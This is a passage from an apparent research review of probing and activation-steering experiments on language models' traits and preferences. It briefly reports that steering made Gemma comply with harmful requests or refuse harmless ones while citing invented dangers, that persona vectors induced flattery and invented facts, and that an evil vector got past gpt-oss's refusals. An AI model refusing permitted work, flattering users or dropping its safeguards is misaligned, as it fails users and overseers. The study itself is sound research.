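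This success is compatible with the failure of probe steering in *The Steerable Self*. Martorell and Bianchi call their directions probes, but they calculated them from averages and variances instead of training a classifier, so their directions should lie closer to the mean difference than ordinary probe weights do.

The test is limited evidence of usable steering. The judge always compared a positive push with a negative one, never with the unsteered model. A vector could therefore score well if it made a model bored but could not make it more interested, or if it damaged the text in only one direction, because rambling text looks distracted. For impulsivity in Llama 3.2 1B, the judge's accuracy did not increase with the strength of steering. At the median accuracy of 82%, the judge preferred the wrong response in 18% of comparisons, though some of these must be the judge's mistakes.

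Martorell and Bianchi tested random directions only on the models' ratings of their own states. They prompted Llama 3.2 1B and 3B to rate states such as interest from 0 to 9 while steering the models along the probe or one of 20 random directions of the same length. In four of the eight combinations of model and trait, steering along the probe changed the rating more than steering along any of the random directions.

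Self-ratings are a poor measure of steering. Asking for a rating moved the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last response moved it just as far. Only 9 of the 32 combinations produced a rating that was more closely associated with the probe for its own trait than with any other probe. An experimenter who steers a model towards curiosity and then asks how curious it feels may be measuring the effect of the question, so the model's ordinary responses to ordinary requests are a better test.

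### How the experiments compare

The table shows the results of the four tests for each experiment, with separate columns for random directions and prompts. "Open" means there is no evidence either way.

| Experiment and direction | Dose | Coherence | Other abilities | Beats random direction | Beats prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Steerable Self*, mean difference | works both ways | open | open | open | open |
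| *The Steerable Self*, probe weights | unreliable | open | open | open | open |
| Wu and colleagues, mean difference | tested upwards only | poor overall score | relevance falls with dose | open | no |
| Wu and colleagues, probe weights | tested upwards only | poor overall score | relevance falls with dose | open | no |
| Braun and colleagues, mean difference (7B model) | right on average, reversed on a third of questions | open | open | open | open |
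| Genadi and colleagues, residual-stream probe | erratic | often damaged | first answers about as accurate | no, in Llama | no |
| Genadi and colleagues, attention heads | fairly steady in Gemma | mostly preserved | first answers about as accurate | yes in Llama, unclear in Gemma | varies by benchmark |
| Martorell and Bianchi, scaled mean difference | the two ends differ | open | open | half the cases, on self-ratings only | open |

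The experiment on attention heads in Llama 3.2 3B comes closest to passing. It mainly lacks a test of abilities outside question answering, such as arithmetic or programming, and a prompt baseline that someone has tried to improve. The system prompt told the models not to agree blindly with incorrect statements, but it did not mention challenges to their own answers. Adding a line such as "if the user doubts your answer, check it again and change it only if you find a mistake" would make the baseline fairer.

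## Results from larger models

Steering made Llama 3.2 3B stand firm mainly when it was right, but most experiments on small models were much less successful. The models may be too small to represent such traits clearly, the experimenters may have had too few examples, or they may have chosen traits that are hard to steer in any model. Larger models help separate these explanations, because if an experiment fails in the same way at 70 billion parameters, small size can't be the whole reason.

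### The same test at several sizes

In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) compared smaller and larger models from the same families: Gemma with 2 and 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion, and Llama with 3 and 8 billion. They showed each model the 60 statements of a Big Five questionnaire and asked which trait each statement measures. Linear probes then predicted the trait from the hidden state at the last token. Probe accuracy rose steeply over the first fifth of the layers and then levelled off, and the curves for the smaller and larger models were very similar.

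This tests only recognition, not behaviour. It also uses just 60 statements, so the standard error at 80% accuracy is about five points, and the test could miss a modest effect of model size.

Harada and Hamada found the same gap between reading a trait and steering it in an 8-billion-parameter Llama. They forced the neurons most selective for one trait, up to 30% of those available, to extreme values. For some traits, the probe's prediction then switched to the intended trait in more than 80% of trials. The effect on the label the model generated reached only about 50% and often spilled over to other traits.

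Model size seemed to matter much more in Li and colleagues' experiment on states such as self-assessed capability and perceived risk. The table adds their steering results. The third column counts the states whose behavioural score rose or fell by at least 0.10 when they steered along that state's direction. The last column counts the scores that moved the predicted way when they added all six directions at once.

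| Model | Average probe accuracy | States changed by steering, out of 6 | Scores moving as predicted, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63% | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 85% | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 2 | 5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 100% | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-4 Scout (109B) | 74% | 2 | 3 |

The trend in the second column is clear, but size may not be the cause. The 30-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, while the 14-billion-parameter model uses all 14 billion. The rise from 85% to 100% therefore came with a large fall in the number of parameters used per token. The labels also came from one pair of framings for each state, and Noël showed that the choice of framing can reverse the sign of a scaling trend.

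The steering results are weaker evidence. If each of six scores were equally likely to go up or down, at least five would move the right way about 11% of the time. One unit of steering was a push of length 1 in every model, regardless of the usual length of its hidden states, so the effective strength may have differed greatly between models. Li and colleagues also emphasise that steering Qwen3-14B towards higher self-assessed capability raised its accuracy on maths problems from 25% to 44%. Those percentages fit a test of 16 questions, the number they used when adding all six directions. If this test was the same size, the model went from four correct answers to seven.

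The probes averaged 94% accuracy on new questions with the same framings in Qwen3-14B, and on some states the transfer was close to perfect. The larger Qwen models did somewhat worse, mainly because some of their best probes came from the first two layers, where the model has processed little beyond the wording.

In Llama-4 Scout, accuracy on the new questions was only 54%. Li and colleagues suggest that this model represents the states less well, but a shortage of data could also be the cause. Every accuracy they list for Llama-4's layers is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests a test set of seven examples instead of the intended 80. A probe that guesses at random would get at least five of seven right 23% of the time, and they took the best of 48 layers. The scores for Qwen3-235B are also multiples of one seventh, but its probes scored 100% at most of the listed layers, so a small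 sample alone doesn't explain the difference between the two models.

### A 70-billion-parameter model playing characters

In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano, and briefly explain each answer. This produced five trait scores and a description for every character. They then put each description in the model's instructions, asked the model ten ordinary questions, and recorded its hidden states. At each layer, they used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted each trait score.

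Scores on a scale can capture degrees of a trait, which a simple contrast between "extraverted" and "introverted" can't. But the regression for each trait had at most 41 data points, even though there were 406 characters. Frising and Balcells averaged the hidden states of all characters with the same score before fitting, and ten items scored from 1 to 5 allow only 41 possible totals. With so few points, only tests on new material are informative.

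In one such test, the directions cleanly separated adjectives associated with high and low scores on each trait, especially in the middle to late layers. However, the adjective was in the prompt, so the model only had to represent a word in its input.

To test steering, the experimenters had the model choose the five statements that best described it from a list of five extraverted and five introverted ones. As they increased the strength of steering, the choices moved steadily from introverted to extraverted statements. This worked reliably only with the direction computed from hidden states averaged over the prompt, not with the direction from the last token, which had separated the adjectives.

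Even the reliable vector stopped working when a few sentences in the prompt described an extraverted character. The model kept choosing extraverted statements at every steering strength. Prompting also outperformed steering in Wu and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2 2B.

Steering had little visible effect on open-ended answers. Frising and Balcells judged this by reading the outputs, without scoring them, so they could have missed a small change in style. They also added the vector only at the last token of the prompt. That may be enough to affect a choice among listed statements, but a long answer might need the vector added at every token. The result still shows that a model more than 20 times the size of Llama 3.2 3B can have directions that detect personality well without giving good control over it.

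### Labels from the model's own choices

Gilg and colleagues offer the best evidence that one direction can both read and control something like a disposition. They gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks and let the model choose which one to do. The pool of 6,000 tasks included real user requests, maths problems and harmful requests. From the choices, they estimated a utility $\mu$ for each task, a number that is higher for tasks the model tends to choose. In models of this type, the probability of choosing task A over task B is

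$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ describe how inconsistent the choices are. A linear probe then learned to predict the utilities from the hidden state at the end of each task's text. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When the experimenters left a whole topic out of the training data, the correlations on that topic's tasks were still 0.83 and 0.87.

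Labels based on which of two tasks the model picks, like other behavioural labels, don't depend on an instruction that the probe could detect. They also need little interpretation, whereas a judge assigning labels may confuse humility with politeness.

The probe could still be detecting only the kind of task, since models tend to reject harmful requests. To test this, Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on the output of a separate text-embedding model, which represents what a task says but not what Gemma or Qwen would choose. The second probe predicted the utilities less well than the first.

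The researchers also kept the tasks fixed and changed the preferences. In one test, the prompt contained a ten-sentence biography, and only one sentence differed between versions, such as whether the person found talks about AI fascinating or dull. They compared probe scores for 50 tasks across versions. The task matching the changed sentence showed the largest change in score in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen. The prompt stated the preference here, but the probe's training data contained no such statements.

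When Gemma played an evil character, the probe's usual ranking of harmless over harmful tasks reversed. The text-embedding probe still ranked harmless tasks higher. In Qwen, the gap between the two kinds of task shrank but did not reverse. Across six personas, the probe trained on the default assistant predicted each persona's choices better than the assistant's own utilities did.

The experimenters steered the model by adding the probe's direction to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from the tokens of the other. At layer 23 of Gemma, this moved the probability of choosing the first task between about 0.01 and 0.99, depending on the sign. A random direction of the same size had no effect. Steering only one of the two tasks had about half the effect.

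This probe's weights steered well, even though probe weights often failed to steer in other experiments. The probe used ridge regression, whose directions form the same kind of family that Sadeghi and Becker studied, with utility scores in place of two classes. A heavy penalty on large weights could have kept the probe close to the utility-score counterpart of the mean difference. It probably also helped that the experimenters pushed the two options in opposite directions, which directly changes how they compare. Experimenters usually can't apply a humility vector this way, because the prompt doesn't contain a hedged answer and an assertive one for the model to choose between.

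The direction controls more than preferences. Adding it throughout the text raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, while subtracting it made the model refuse harmless requests and cite invented dangers. Gemma also doesn't seem to depend on the direction. Removing it from the hidden states left at least 98% of choices unchanged, while removing a random direction changed about 4 to 25% of them. Random directions might have a larger effect because they overlap with some coordinates in Gemma 3 that vary hugely, which a fitted probe tends to avoid.

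In Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe was more accurate than in Gemma, but steering barely worked. The largest change in the probability of a choice was 0.06 at the standard strength, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. Even at up to 40 times that strength, it never exceeded 0.17. The pilot used only ten pairs of tasks, but an effect as large as Gemma's would still have been obvious. Qwen is also a mixture of experts, which may make it harder to steer, so the failure can't be attributed to size. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports that an accurate probe for risk calibration did not steer another mixture-of-experts model, and that directions for five traits mostly shared a single axis of agency.

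### Traits outside a model's default behaviour

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to find a trait's direction from a short definition. A language model writes prompts that elicit opposite behaviours, and the direction is the mean difference between the two kinds of response. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, steering along these directions made the models talk about unethical acts, flatter users or invent facts.

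The vectors also predicted a trait before the response began, but the system prompts in this test encouraged or discouraged the trait to varying degrees, so the vectors may have detected the instruction. A test on training data is more convincing. Anthropic used the vectors to select real conversations expected to increase a trait, and models trained on them showed more of it than models trained on random conversations. This held even after a language model had removed conversations that openly displayed the trait.

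These traits are mostly faults that developers try to train out. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi tested a much wider range of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A judge scored each trait from 0 to 100. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and steering added at most 10 points, and steerable if it scored below 70 without steering and steering added at least 10.

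Qwen had 28 steerable traits and 24 natural ones, while gpt-oss had 18 steerable and 29 natural. The largest gains were for exaggerated or undesirable traits, such as hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy. Curiosity, epistemic humility and all nine traits related to carrying out tasks were natural in both models. A psychologist who didn't know the results rated the 17 traits concerning clinicians and marked ten as undesirable. None of those ten was natural in either model.

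So virtues may appear hard to steer because developers have already trained models to show them. Subtracting the vectors would have been a better test of control, but Zeng and colleagues did not do this systematically, and they had no random vectors for comparison. The judge also scored how strongly a response expressed humility, not whether the doubts it expressed matched its errors.

gpt-oss refused to write evil responses, so the experimenters had no examples from which to compute an evil vector. They instead computed one from a version of the model that someone had fine-tuned to be less scrupulous. Adding this vector to the original model raised its average evil score to as much as 62. Failing to find a direction with the usual procedure therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks one.

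### Size, data or easier traits

Better representation in larger models probably explains some of the difference. The probe scores from Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-14B fit this explanation. In Billa's Pythia models, the logit lens also read more concepts as size increased, up to 2.8 billion parameters. But the results for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen-3.5-122B show that larger size does not reliably close the gap between reading and steering. Good probes don't always require a larger model either. Kazei's correctness probes did much better in Llama 3.2 3B than in the slightly larger Qwen3-4B.

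The amount of data could by itself explain much of the difference. Gilg and colleagues fitted their probe on 4,000 tasks, while Sadasivan had 100 responses. In the earlier example with 1,536 equally variable coordinates, going from 100 examples to 4,000 would raise the estimated direction's AUROC from 0.54 to 0.67. Estimating a direction equally well usually takes more examples in a larger model, because its hidden states have more coordinates. With Gemma-3-27B's 5,376 coordinates and 100 examples, the AUROC would be only 0.52, unless the larger model also separated the classes more widely.

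Results also depend on the trait. Sycophancy and exaggeration can increase well beyond their usual levels, and each looks similar from one answer to the next. Preferences between tasks yield thousands of clear labels. Humility lacks these advantages, and nobody has shown that it becomes easy to steer at 70 billion parameters.

No experiment appears to have varied only model size while using behavioural labels for a virtue. The closest is Kazei's comparison of two Qwen3 models on PopQA, in which the correctness probe's advantage over the text classifiers was only slightly bigger for the larger model. However, correctness is not a disposition, and both models are small.

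A fuller test could use five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with the same number of labelled responses from each. Larger models make fewer mistakes, so the same questions would yield fewer wrong answers on which to test humility. The experimenter could give the larger models harder questions, but then the questions would differ as well as the model size. Running the test once with the same questions and once with questions chosen to match error rates would show whether the result depends on the choice of questions.
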